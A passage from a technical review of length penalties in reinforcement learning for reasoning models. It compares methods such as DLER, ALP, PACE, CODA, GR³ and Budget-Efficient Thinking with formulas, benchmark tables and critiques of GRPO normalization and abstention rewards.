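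All three models still wrote far more than 2,000 tokens on AIME when the test allowed it. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the models kept their ability to reason at length. The all-zero groups probably helped, because when every attempt at a hard problem ran over the limit, those attempts did not train the model to write shorter ones.

### DLER and the case for better optimization

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue that the usual loss of accuracy comes from faults in the optimization, and that developers have wrongly blamed another part of training. They kept the same simple penalty, a zero reward for any answer longer than 4,000 tokens, but changed three parts of GRPO. They trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem.

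A tight token limit makes rewards noisier, which biases the advantages GRPO computes. The researchers' measure of reward spread within a group of rollouts rose from 0.29 with a 16,000-token limit to 0.40 with a 4,000-token one. To reduce the bias, they subtract each group's mean reward as GRPO does, but divide by the whole batch's standard deviation instead of the group's. If 15 of 16 rollouts succeed and one exceeds the limit, GRPO gives the long one an advantage of −3.87. With a batch standard deviation of 0.4, it would get about −2.3.

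The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling with standard GRPO, but with the new division it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points higher at a similar length. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* also found this combination more robust in training without a tight limit. The theoretical argument in *DLER* is weaker than the experiment, because its proof that noise increases the bias assumes that the average of 1/D, where D is the group's standard deviation, rises with the noise, when it falls.

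Entropy measures how much a model's choices of next token vary. When it falls too far, the model stops trying new approaches. GRPO limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value, and ignores tokens that would exceed this cap. Only about 1% of tokens reached a cap, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the cap to 1.28, as *DAPO* had done, and entropy recovered after an initial drop.

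Rewards were sparse at the start of training, when all 16 rollouts failed on nearly half of the problems, mostly because they ran over the length limit. Later, all 16 succeeded on nearly 40%. The researchers discarded the rollouts in both cases and drew new problems until the batch was full.

Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, they shortened quickly and then grew again towards the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the early plateau to overfitting to easy problems. But all-correct groups don't affect the update here, so they can't cause the plateau directly. The benefit more likely comes from filling each batch with problems that do affect the update.

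The full recipe restored the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy after 450 steps. The table shows accuracy and average token count on the two hardest test sets. It also includes a stronger 8-billion-parameter model that the team trained with a 6,000-token limit.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | OlympiadBench before | OlympiadBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 29.8% / 16,916 | 34.4% / 3,551 | 44.1% / 11,620 | 48.3% / 2,563 |
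| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 55.4% / 13,241 | 55.6% / 3,230 | 58.2% / 8,837 | 60.5% / 2,592 |
| Llama-Nemotron, 8B | 66.4% / 9,899 | 63.5% / 3,867 | 64.3% / 6,755 | 65.6% / 2,843 |

Across five math test sets, average length fell by 77% for the smallest model and 69% for the 7-billion-parameter one, and both became slightly more accurate on every set. Much of the reduction came from wrong answers. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its right answers from 245 to 108.

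The Nemotron model lost almost three points on AIME, which the researchers attribute to public training problems that were too easy for it. They recovered the loss by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The combined model scored 66.7% with 5,013 tokens. The loss could also be chance, because *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* puts the standard deviation of a 16-sample AIME average at 1.8 points, which implies about 2.5 points for the difference between two such averages.

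Liu and colleagues also combined their recipe with three length penalties more elaborate than the plain limit. Compared with the limit, these penalties either shortened answers and lowered accuracy or raised accuracy and lengthened answers. Training with the limit also took less compute, because it stops long rollouts early.

### Whether hard problems still lose out

DLER shows that a simple length penalty doesn't have to lower accuracy on hard problems. Its average scores on AIME held up under a limit far below the length of the original answers, but those averages don't show whether the model can still solve the same problems. The next table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

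| Attempts per problem | Original model | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.4% | 55.6% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 81.3% | 73.2% |
| 16 | 83.3% | 75.2% |

With one attempt per problem, the two models perform equally well, but with 16 attempts the original scores about eight percentage points higher. The trained model's successes must therefore be concentrated on fewer problems, and the problems it no longer solves are those the original solved only some of the time. The trained model needed 256 attempts to reach 83.3%.

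Liu and colleagues emphasize that those 256 short attempts, run in parallel, took 85 seconds, compared with 221 seconds for the original model's 16 long ones. But the short attempts used more tokens in total, about 830,000 compared with about 210,000, based on the average lengths above.

The length limit may not have caused the narrower range of solved problems. Cursor notes that, according to a growing body of research, reinforcement learning often raises average accuracy by concentrating on solutions the model already finds, with or without a length penalty. Cursor found no trade-off between average accuracy and the range of problems solved in Composer 2, which it trained with a length penalty. Running the DLER recipe with a generous limit would help separate the two explanations.

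Such a run would also provide a fairer baseline for accuracy. The DeepSeek models had not been through reinforcement learning, so further training could improve them and hide a loss caused by the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* lists a score of 69.0% on AIME 2024 for NVIDIA's earlier model, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained with limits that rose from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. DLER's version scored 55.6%. The training problems and schedules differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the limit, but a model that kept its original accuracy may still have missed a large improvement.

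DLER also doesn't test the penalty most likely to make a model give up, which is a fixed penalty per token combined with standard GRPO. In DLER, a wrong answer scores zero at any length. The recipe also adds two protections that standard GRPO lacks: it doesn't divide by each group's standard deviation, and it discards groups in which every rollout fails. Even with these protections, if all correct solutions to a problem exceed 4,000 tokens, its rollouts all score zero, and the recipe discards them until the model finds a shorter solution.

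## Penalties that ease on hard problems or long tasks

Fixed token penalties and length limits are the same for every problem. Several methods instead lower the penalty on problems that the current model rarely solves. This requires no extra sampling, because each group's pass rate already roughly measures difficulty.

### Scaling the price by the pass rate

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, introduced the Adaptive Length Penalty, or ALP, which Li and colleagues later tested against DRPO. If p is the pass rate and K is the number of rollouts in the group, a rollout of ℓ tokens earns

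reward = c − β × ℓ × max(p, 1/K)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer sets β, the price per token when every rollout is correct. In their abstract, Xiang and colleagues describe the penalty as scaling inversely with the solve rate, but the formula multiplies by that rate, so tokens cost more on easy problems. Wrong answers pay the same price as right ones.

Suppose β is 0.00005, the highest value in the earlier worked example. The model solves the easy problem 98% of the time, so the penalty is about 0.000049 per token, or about 0.05 for a 1,000-token attempt. It solves the hard problem 30% of the time, so the penalty is 0.000015 per token, and a 12,000-token attempt is penalized 0.18 instead of 0.60. This raises the average reward for the full attempt at the hard problem from −0.30 to 0.12. A 100-token guess in the same group has an average reward of about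 0.02, so the full attempt is the better choice.

If no rollout succeeds, the penalty per token falls to β/K. With 16 rollouts, that is about 0.0000031 per token, or about 0.04 for a failed attempt of 12,000 tokens. Xiang and colleagues deliberately keep some penalty on unsolved problems.

The penalty per token also falls as a model starts to give up, which should slow the shift towards guessing. In the earlier example of a model stuck on 4,000-token half-attempts, a half-attempt got a higher reward than a guess only when the penalty was below about 0.0000026 per token. ALP's lowest penalty is just above that threshold with 16 rollouts and just below it with 32. Xiang and colleagues give both rollout counts for their own training, in different places.

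They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models for 100 steps with β at 0.0000001. The table shows accuracy and average tokens.

| Model | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 81% / 2,326 | 47% / 3,309 | 22% / 3,906 |
| DeepScaleR with ALP | 80% / 646 | 51% / 2,107 | 24% / 2,254 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B version | 72% / 2,804 | 36% / 3,606 | 12% / 4,007 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with ALP | 81% / 862 | 51% / 2,107 | 25% / 3,331 |

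ALP made DeepScaleR's answers about 50% shorter across the three sets, with the largest cut on the easiest one. But the test stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, which favours a model that writes less. With a higher limit, DeepScaleR scored about 40% on AIME 2024 in Hou and colleagues' tests. The results therefore show that ALP helps a model finish within 4,096 tokens, but not whether the model can still solve problems that take 10,000.

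Xiang and colleagues also compared how several models split their tokens between easy and hard problems. They ranked the problems by each model's solve rate and divided the average length on the hardest 30% by the average length on the easiest 30%.

| Model | Tokens on hard problems ÷ tokens on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ALP | 5.35 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 4.57 |
| ThinkPrune | 2.81 |
| DeepScaleR, no length penalty | 2.41 |
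| L1-Max, a maximum length given in the prompt | 1.36 |
| L1-Exact, an exact length given in the prompt | 1.01 |

ALP used 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems, while L1-Exact used 50%. On MATH-500, ALP's responses averaged about 500 tokens on the easiest problems and nearly 3,000 on the hardest.

ALP shortened answers to both hard and easy problems but shortened the easy ones more, so a high ratio doesn't mean that the model uses more tokens on hard problems than it used to. Arora and Zanette's penalty ignores the pass rate, yet its ratio is not much lower. Xiang and colleagues used published models with different training data and, in some cases, different starting points, so the gap between the two ratios may have little to do with the pass rate.

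A count of key phrases suggests that the model cut backtracking and checking more than proportionally. ALP's answers were 49% as long as DeepScaleR's, but they contained only 38% as many signs of backtracking and 34% as many signs of checking. Those habits may be essential on hard problems, even if they are padding on easy ones.

### When group normalization cancels the easing

At the strength that Xiang and colleagues used, the penalty for even a 16,000-token answer is less than 0.002. As in Li and colleagues' test of ALP, the shortening therefore probably comes mainly from groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect.

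The pass rate is the same for every rollout in a group, so in those groups it cancels along with β. The table shows how much 1,000 extra tokens change a rollout's advantage if lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. It assumes that Xiang and colleagues kept GRPO's usual division.

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | ALP's price per token | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000006 | −0.5 |
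| 4 | 0.000000025 | −0.00006 |
| 8 | 0.00000005 | −0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.000000094 | −0.0004 |
| 16 | 0.0000001 | −0.5 |

Problems that the model sometimes solves are well protected from the pressure towards short answers. But that pressure is as strong on problems the model always fails as on problems it always solves, even though the formula sets the length penalty 16 times lower for the ones it always fails.

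The small constant that software adds to the standard deviation can restore part of the difference. If the constant were 0.0001, the −0.5 would shrink to about −0.06 in the all-wrong group and to −0.33 in the all-correct one. The easing would then depend on this constant, which few developers think about.

One of Xiang and colleagues' comparisons fits this account. They trained the DeepSeek model with β at 0.0000001 and at a tenth of that. Its MATH-500 answers shrank from 2,804 tokens to 679 with the higher β and to 1,063 with the lower one, a much smaller difference than the tenfold change in β would suggest. Both runs also had a 4,096-token limit during training, which would have shortened answers by itself.

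*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* derives the general form of the problem, in which adding a length term to the reward shifts the advantages even when the correctness rewards barely distinguish better rollouts from worse ones. A developer can avoid this by dropping the division, or by normalizing length separately and then applying the pass rate, as DDCA does.

### Three later designs

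Designs from 2026 change how quickly the length penalty rises with the pass rate and what happens to wrong answers. The table shows the share of the full penalty that applies to a correct answer in a group of 16. A negative number is a bonus for length.

| Correct rollouts | ALP and Apriel-Reasoner | PACE | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.005 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0 |
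| 12 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**PACE** comes from Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. A rollout earns

c − (1 − cos(πp/2)) × (ℓ − shortest)/(longest − shortest)

The cosine keeps the penalty low until the model solves a problem fairly often. When every rollout fails, the penalty is zero, so short failures score no better than long ones. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the length penalty also applies to wrong answers, but even the longest correct answer scores above the shortest wrong one.

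PACE also protects the start of the reasoning. Early in training, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the first 512 tokens of each rollout, taken from its shortest correct solution if it has one. This prefix shrinks to zero over 100 steps. Starting partway into a working solution probably inflates the model's pass rate, and with it the length penalty.

When Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without the pass-rate scaling, its accuracy fell from 52.7% to 42.5% on AIME 2024 and from 93.1% to 80.2% on MATH-500, with answers of about the same length. With neither protection, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 96% on the easiest level to 7% on the hardest. These results are strong evidence that a uniform penalty was harmful in their setup. However, a full-strength uniform penalty is also heavier on average than a scaled one, so a weaker uniform penalty might have done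 less damage.

*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter ServiceNow model of the same name. The training method starts from a gradual penalty like DAPO's, which rises from 0 to 1 over the last 2,000 tokens before a limit of 16,000. For correct answers, the method multiplies this penalty by the pass rate. Wrong answers and rollouts that reach the limit unfinished receive the full penalty.

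Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, at 10,000 and 15,500 tokens, and the six wrong ones are too short to be penalized. The ordinary penalty cuts the longer solution's reward to 0.25 and its GRPO advantage to +0.28. With the pass-rate scaling, its reward is 0.81 and its advantage is +1.48, compared with +1.96 for the shorter solution.

Pardinas and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same data with each version of the penalty. They tested the results on competition math, graduate-level science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and programming (LiveCodeBench), with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

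| Training | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.3% / 16,600 | 68.8% / 10,500 | 76.4% / 3,500 | 61.4% / 14,900 |
| Ordinary penalty | 71.7% / 11,100 | 68.9% / 4,500 | 75.6% / 1,500 | 67.7% / 7,000 |
| Eased on hard problems | 78.3% / 11,300 | 69.8% / 5,800 | 77.3% / 1,900 | 70.8% / 7,400 |

The eased penalty gave better results on all four tests, with only 2% more tokens on AIME. The AIME scores average 600 answers from two training runs, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the difference, but two runs give little information about how much results vary from one training run to another.

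Pardinas and colleagues then sorted the 30 AIME problems by how often the model with the ordinary penalty solved them. The next table shows accuracy and the average length of correct answers.

| Solve rate with ordinary penalty | Problems | Ordinary penalty | Eased penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 10% / 21,766 | 22% / 23,259 |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30% / 5,499 | 80% / 6,310 |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% / 15,192 | 88% / 12,320 |
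| 75% or more | 19 | 96% / 6,170 | 94% / 5,818 |

Accuracy on the six hardest problems more than doubled, but that gain adds only 2.4 points to the overall score. The five problems in the middle add 5.4 points, and the easiest group lowers the score by about 1.3. Sorting problems by one model's results also makes the other model look better on those where the first did badly, partly because some of the first model's bad results were due to chance.

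The correct answers to the hardest problems averaged more than 20,000 tokens, which is more than the limit allowed in training. Attempts that long were always cut off and received the full penalty, so the eased penalty can't have rewarded them directly. Perhaps it discouraged long reasoning less in general, and this effect carried over to the test.

**CODA** leaves most problems alone. The reward in *CODA* is

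c × (1 + 0.2 × (h − e) × σ(z))

where σ(z) is a score between 0 and 1 that rises with a rollout's length relative to its group. The easy weight e rises from 0 at a pass rate of 75% to 1 at 100%. The hard weight h rises from 0 at 25% to 1 as the pass rate approaches zero. Between those thresholds length has no effect on the reward, and wrong answers always earn zero. The method subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the weights keep their intended effect.

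The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with no earlier reinforcement learning. ASRR is another penalty that eases on difficult problems.

| Training | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length penalty | 92.5% / 825 | 29.6% / 8,077 | 22.1% / 7,389 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 92.5% / 391 | 25.4% / 7,327 | 20.8% / 6,247 |
| ASRR | 92.5% / 326 | 26.7% / 6,745 | 18.8% / 5,950 |
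| CODA | 92.5% / 311 | 29.6% / 8,023 | 22.9% / 7,275 |

CODA removed 62% of the tokens on school arithmetic and almost none on AIME. Models with 4 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. CODA stayed within 1.3 points of plain GRPO on both AIME sets, while the other two penalties lost about 2 to 5 points. ASRR's losses suggest that easing the penalty isn't enough if the reduced penalty still shortens answers to hard problems.

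The bonus for long solutions seems to matter less than the absence of a penalty. AIME answers were not longer than under plain GRPO, and changing the size of the bonus within a reasonable range made little difference. Extending the bonus to wrong answers made the model write much more without becoming more accurate. Doubling the penalty on easy problems lowered the correctness reward during training, so developers still have to choose the strength of the penalty carefully.

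### Noisy pass rates

A group of 8 or 16 rollouts gives only a rough estimate of difficulty. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, about four in five groups of 16 rollouts will contain between 3 and 7 successes. ALP's penalty per token for the same problem can therefore more than double from one group to the next, and it is highest when the group contains the most successes to learn from. A group with no successes also does not show whether the problem is hard or impossible for the model.

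CODA's wide neutral zone makes it less sensitive to this noise. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, the solve rate measured in a group would exceed the 75% threshold in only about 6% of groups, usually by a little.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard*, consider it intractable to measure difficulty accurately from so few rollouts. They keep a running average of accuracy on each problem and penalize length only when the current group of rollouts does better than that average. This removes the penalty on any problem where accuracy has dropped, whereas many methods that track accuracy over the whole training set would not detect a decline on a few hard problems.

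The average moves a fifth of the way towards a better result but only a twentieth of the way towards a worse one, so it settles above the model's true accuracy. For a problem with a steady pass rate of 30% and groups of 16, it would settle at about 36%. The length penalty would then apply in only roughly a third of groups, though chance would still decide which ones.

When the penalty does apply, it applies only to correct answers and grows with their length relative to the shortest correct answer the model has ever given to that problem. Luo and colleagues also reward entropy, more strongly on problems with below-average accuracy. They argue that pressure to be brief makes a model settle too early on a few approaches, which hurts most on hard problems.

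Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.6% to 53.8%, while its answers shortened from 10,382 tokens to 6,824. A model trained on the same data with Arora and Zanette's penalty scored 50.2% with 9,517 tokens. With 16 attempts per problem, the model trained with the new method solved as many problems as the original model, and the one trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty solved one fewer. The experiments don't separate the effect of the running average from that of the entropy reward.

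Even a perfectly measured pass rate doesn't measure how many tokens a problem needs. A model may solve a long calculation 95% of the time, but only by writing 12,000 tokens. All the pass-rate methods would treat this problem as easy and apply nearly the full length penalty, or most of it in CODA's case.

### Measuring length against the group

A relative penalty such as Arora and Zanette's can handle such problems, but its effect depends on how it scales differences in length. Arora and Zanette scale them by the standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths. If that is 100 tokens on an easy problem and 3,000 on a hard one, an answer 100 tokens above average on the easy problem gets the same penalty as an answer 3,000 tokens above average on the hard one.

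*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that this makes a model shorten its answers to easy problems too much and leave its answers to hard problems too long. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 before training and after 800 steps with different rewards. GR³, or Group Relative Reward Rescaling, is the paper's method.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
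| Before training | 83.9% / 5,399 | 30.0% / 16,531 |
| GRPO, no length penalty | 87.2% / 5,788 | 41.0% / 12,885 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.01 | 76.0% / 1,349 | 41.4% / 9,544 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty, α = 0.2 | 60.5% / 1,265 | 41.3% / 10,412 |
| GR³ | 88.7% / 2,405 | 44.0% / 8,760 |

Here the penalties hurt performance on the easier set, whereas the usual worry is about hard problems. In one example, the task is to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. A model trained with one of these penalties wrote a single garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

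GR³ uses the group's average length m as its yardstick and multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

reward = c / (1 + 0.33 × ℓ/m)

On a problem where answers average 1,000 tokens, a correct answer 1,000 tokens over the average loses 0.15. On a problem where they average 12,000, it loses about 0.015 for the same excess. When a model's answers become uniform in length, the average shrinks far less than the spread, so a few extra words never trigger a large penalty.

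The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference length. The experiments used GRPO, which Arora and Zanette had rejected for their penalty because it magnifies length differences in all-correct groups. Cutting α twentyfold still left MATH-500 accuracy well below its starting point, as expected if GRPO magnifies those differences. GR³ discards all-correct groups, which may account for part of its advantage.

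The finding also concerns a penalty that divides by the spread of lengths, not one that scales with the pass rate. Pass-rate penalties could fail in the same way, since they are also strongest on easy problems. ALP's MATH-500 score barely changed, but its training lasted only 100 steps.

### A price that falls with length

Cursor takes a different approach in Composer 2. The price of further work depends on how much the model has already done, so no estimate of difficulty is necessary. The penalty is

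C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x measures the effort in a rollout, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Effort includes more than reasoning. It is a weighted sum of the tokens in the model's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

The marginal penalty, or the penalty for one more unit of effort, is (1 + kx)^(−q). It is constant when q is 0. If q is positive, the total penalty keeps rising, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The table uses k = 1 and q = 0.5.

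| Effort so far, x | Total penalty | Price of further effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |

Cursor reasons that users notice any extra effort on a request that needs only a few tool calls, but hardly notice it on a task that takes hundreds.

In the earlier math example, suppose x counts thousands of tokens and the developer scales the penalty so that it is still 0.05 for the 1,000-token easy attempt. The penalty for the 12,000-token hard attempt then falls from 0.60 to about 0.31, which raises that attempt's average reward from −0.30 to about −0.01. A quick guess earns about 0.01, so it still comes out slightly ahead.

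The curve helps more once the model is partway through. After 4,000 tokens, finishing the solution adds 0.17 to the penalty and 0.27 to the chance of success, so the model should continue. At the fixed rate, finishing would add 0.40 to the penalty, and the model should stop. Stopping halfway still gives less reward than either a guess or a full solution, so a model that has already shortened its answers could fail to lengthen them again.

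The penalty for each further step also shrinks during a long, hopeless attempt. Cursor adds the penalty to the reward and doesn't mention exempting failed rollouts, so short failures probably still score above long ones. For four failures of 12,000, 10,000, 8,000 and 2,000 tokens, the curve in this example would give the shortest an advantage of about +0.14, compared with +0.30 under the fixed penalty per token. Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the smaller advantage carries through to the update.

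Cursor found that such penalties led the model to develop efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once. Its account includes no comparison with a fixed-rate penalty or a run without a length penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty's curved shape contributed.

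## Teaching a model which problems to give up

A length penalty does harm when it makes a model abandon problems it could have solved, but some problems are worth abandoning. If a model never solves a problem, using more tokens on it only makes the user wait longer for a wrong answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Nice Fold or Hero Call* that Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, used nearly as many tokens on olympiad problems it never solved as on problems it sometimes solved.

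Ordinary training gives a model no reason to decline a problem. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, declining scores the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might be right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that such rewards teach models to avoid abstention, an explicit decision not to answer. It cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average.

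### Difficulty and solvability

Easing the length penalty when the pass rate is low makes sense for a hard problem that the model solves in two of 16 attempts, but it wastes tokens on one that the model would fail every time.

Zhou and colleagues define solvability as the probability that the current model produces a correct answer. This probability can rise during training, and it depends on the token limit, which was 16,384 in their experiments. A problem that is unsolvable in this sense may still have a solution. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) instead studies puzzles, mazes and math problems that are inherently unsolvable.

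### Budget-Efficient Thinking

Zhou and colleagues' method, Budget-Efficient Thinking (BET), treats tokens as an investment. If s is the model's solvability on a problem and C is the average length of its attempts, the expected net return is

s × r − (1 − s) × φ(C) − αC

Here r is the reward for a correct answer, φ(C) is a penalty for failure that grows with length, and α is the penalty per token. When s is close to zero, the two penalties are almost all that remains.

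During training, BET turns this objective into a reward for each rollout in a group of 16. In the table, ℓ is the rollout's length and L is the token allowance.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.2 × ℓ/L |
| Abstention, if no rollout in the group is correct | +0.1 |
| Abstention, if at least one rollout is correct | −0.8 |

If even one of 16 attempts succeeds, abstaining therefore earns a heavy penalty instead of a reward. Correct answers can also earn a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, but only if the pass rate is above 20%, and long correct answers receive no penalty.

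Before it starts reasoning, the model predicts its chance of success and the share of its token allowance that it will need. Inaccurate predictions reduce the reward slightly, and the penalty for underestimating the tokens is twice as large as the penalty for overestimating them. A prediction of zero tokens counts as an abstention.

A model that almost never abstains may not learn to do so from rewards alone. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on number puzzles with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. After training, it abstained only 0.5% of the time.

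Zhou and colleagues therefore began with 20,000 written examples, built from one attempt at each problem. Where the attempt failed, the example showed the model abstaining immediately. Training on these examples alone cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 63.3% to 35.3%. Reinforcement learning then restored its accuracy and taught it when to abstain. On Omni-Math, a set of olympiad problems, abstentions on problems the original model had solved at least once fell from 9.3% to 0.7%.

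### Where the savings came from

Across seven test sets and three models, BET used 54% fewer reasoning tokens on average. The table shows average accuracy and tokens on the four math sets, counting abstentions as wrong.

| Model | Original | BET | BET, abstention reward of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6% / 10,500 | 74.9% / 4,600 | 75.9% / 5,800 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 61.2% / 8,500 | 64.4% / 4,100 | 65.2% / 5,200 |
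| DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 68.0% / 7,400 | 69.7% / 3,900 | 70.7% / 5,200 |

BET's largest gain in accuracy was 3.2 percentage points, or 4.0 with the smaller abstention reward. Most of this gain probably came from the extra training, because CODA gained 2.6 points on the same 7-billion-parameter model and DR.SAF, another method that uses pass rates, gained 2.8, and neither lets the model abstain. But CODA used 6,000 tokens and DR.SAF used 5,000, compared with BET's 4,100.

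To see where the savings came from, Zhou and colleagues sorted the Omni-Math problems by how often the original Qwen3-4B solved them in 16 attempts. The table shows each method's token use as a share of the original model's.

| Method | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved | Net change in right answers on sometimes-solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 50% | 85% | 81% | −47 |
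| DR.SAF | 28% | 61% | 76% | −3 |
| BET | 44% | 70% | 8% | +48 |

BET kept about 8% of the tokens on problems the original model never solved and 70% on those it sometimes solved. Arora and Zanette's penalty kept more than 70% on the sometimes-solved problems, but the model still lost right answers there. CODA kept 92% of the tokens on the never-solved problems.

The sometimes-solved group includes fairly easy problems, such as those solved in 15 of 16 attempts. BET abstained in 85.7% of attempts at never-solved problems and almost never abstained on problems with an original pass rate above 20%. These figures don't show how often it abandoned problems originally solved in one to three of 16 attempts, which are the solvable problems most at risk.

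Removing parts of the reward shows which ones the model needs in order to give up selectively.

| Version | Omni-Math accuracy | Tokens | Share of original tokens on never-solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5% | 8,600 | 100% |
| Full BET | 55.6% | 3,800 | 8% |
| No brevity bonus | 55.8% | 6,200 | 10% |
| Abstention always earns 0 | 53.4% | 7,500 | 99% |
| No penalty for inaccurate forecasts | 52.8% | 7,100 | 93% |

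Selective abstention depended on both the abstention rewards and the forecasts. When Zhou and colleagues removed only the penalty on the token forecast, accuracy reached 56.3%, but the model used 12,100 tokens, more than before training.

In the version where abstaining always earns 0, the model stopped abstaining within a few steps. This is puzzling because 0 is still better than the negative reward for a failed attempt, and it suggests that the reward table isn't enough to predict what the model learns.

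### How much 16 failures prove

BET treats a problem as unsolvable if all 16 rollouts fail. If the model solves a problem with probability s in each rollout, all 16 fail with probability (1 − s)¹⁶.

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance of no success in 16 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 85% |
| 5% | 44% |
| 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.3% |

Zhou and colleagues checked the label by sampling more attempts. Of the problems the model failed in all eight attempts, it solved 19.31% by the sixteenth. Of those still unsolved, it solved only 0.43% by the twenty-fourth and none of the rest by the thirty-second. They concluded that 16 attempts are enough.

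That drop is surprisingly steep, because problems with a small chance of success should keep producing first successes gradually. For the rate to fall so sharply, nearly all the early changes must have come from problems the model solves roughly 40% of the time or more, but the model would fail such a problem eight times in a row less than 2% of the time.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found no such drop. On OlympiadBench, the model solved 61.4% of problems within 16 attempts, 66.5% within 32 and 78.5% within 256. So 13% of the problems unsolved after 16 attempts were solved by the 32nd, and 44% by the 256th. On AIME 2025, the share solved rose from 26.4% within 16 attempts to 53.3% within 256. This model is older and had a much shorter token limit, so the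 label may be more reliable for Zhou and colleagues' models, but it isn't reliable in general.

Zhou and colleagues accept that the rule can miss rare successes, but argue that this matters little because problems the model rarely solves have a low expected return. That is reasonable when a model answers a user's question once, but during training a rare success may be the only example of a correct solution.

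### When abstention still loses

The large penalty for premature abstention offsets some of these labeling errors. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and n the number of other rollouts that attempt the problem. Leaving out the forecast penalties, abstention earns on average

0.9(1 − q)ⁿ − 0.8

An attempt that uses the whole token allowance earns q − 0.2(1 − q). If q is 5% and the other 15 rollouts all attempt the problem, abstaining earns −0.38 and attempting earns −0.14, so the model does better to try, even though the other rollouts all fail in 46% of groups. If q is 1%, abstaining earns −0.03 and attempting earns −0.19, so abstaining is better. The two rewards are equal when q is about 2.4%.

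This protection weakens as more rollouts abstain, because fewer attempts remain that could succeed. GRPO weakens it further by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The table shows how likely success must be for the rewards, or GRPO's advantages, to favor attempting the problem.

| Rollouts attempting | Break-even by average reward | Break-even by GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.4% | 7% |
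| 8 | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 7% | 18% |
| 1 | 14% | 50% |

The last row shows this flaw most clearly. If 15 rollouts abstain and one attempts the problem, the group contains only two different rewards, and normalization cancels the size of the difference between them. Each abstention gets an advantage of +0.26 if the attempt fails and −0.26 if it succeeds. Training therefore favors abstention unless attempts succeed more than half the time, and a penalty of 0.8 has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1.

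*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives the same shift to 50% for a simpler rule, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses a fixed penalty and abstention earns 0. When answers are rare, GRPO behaves as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developer chose.

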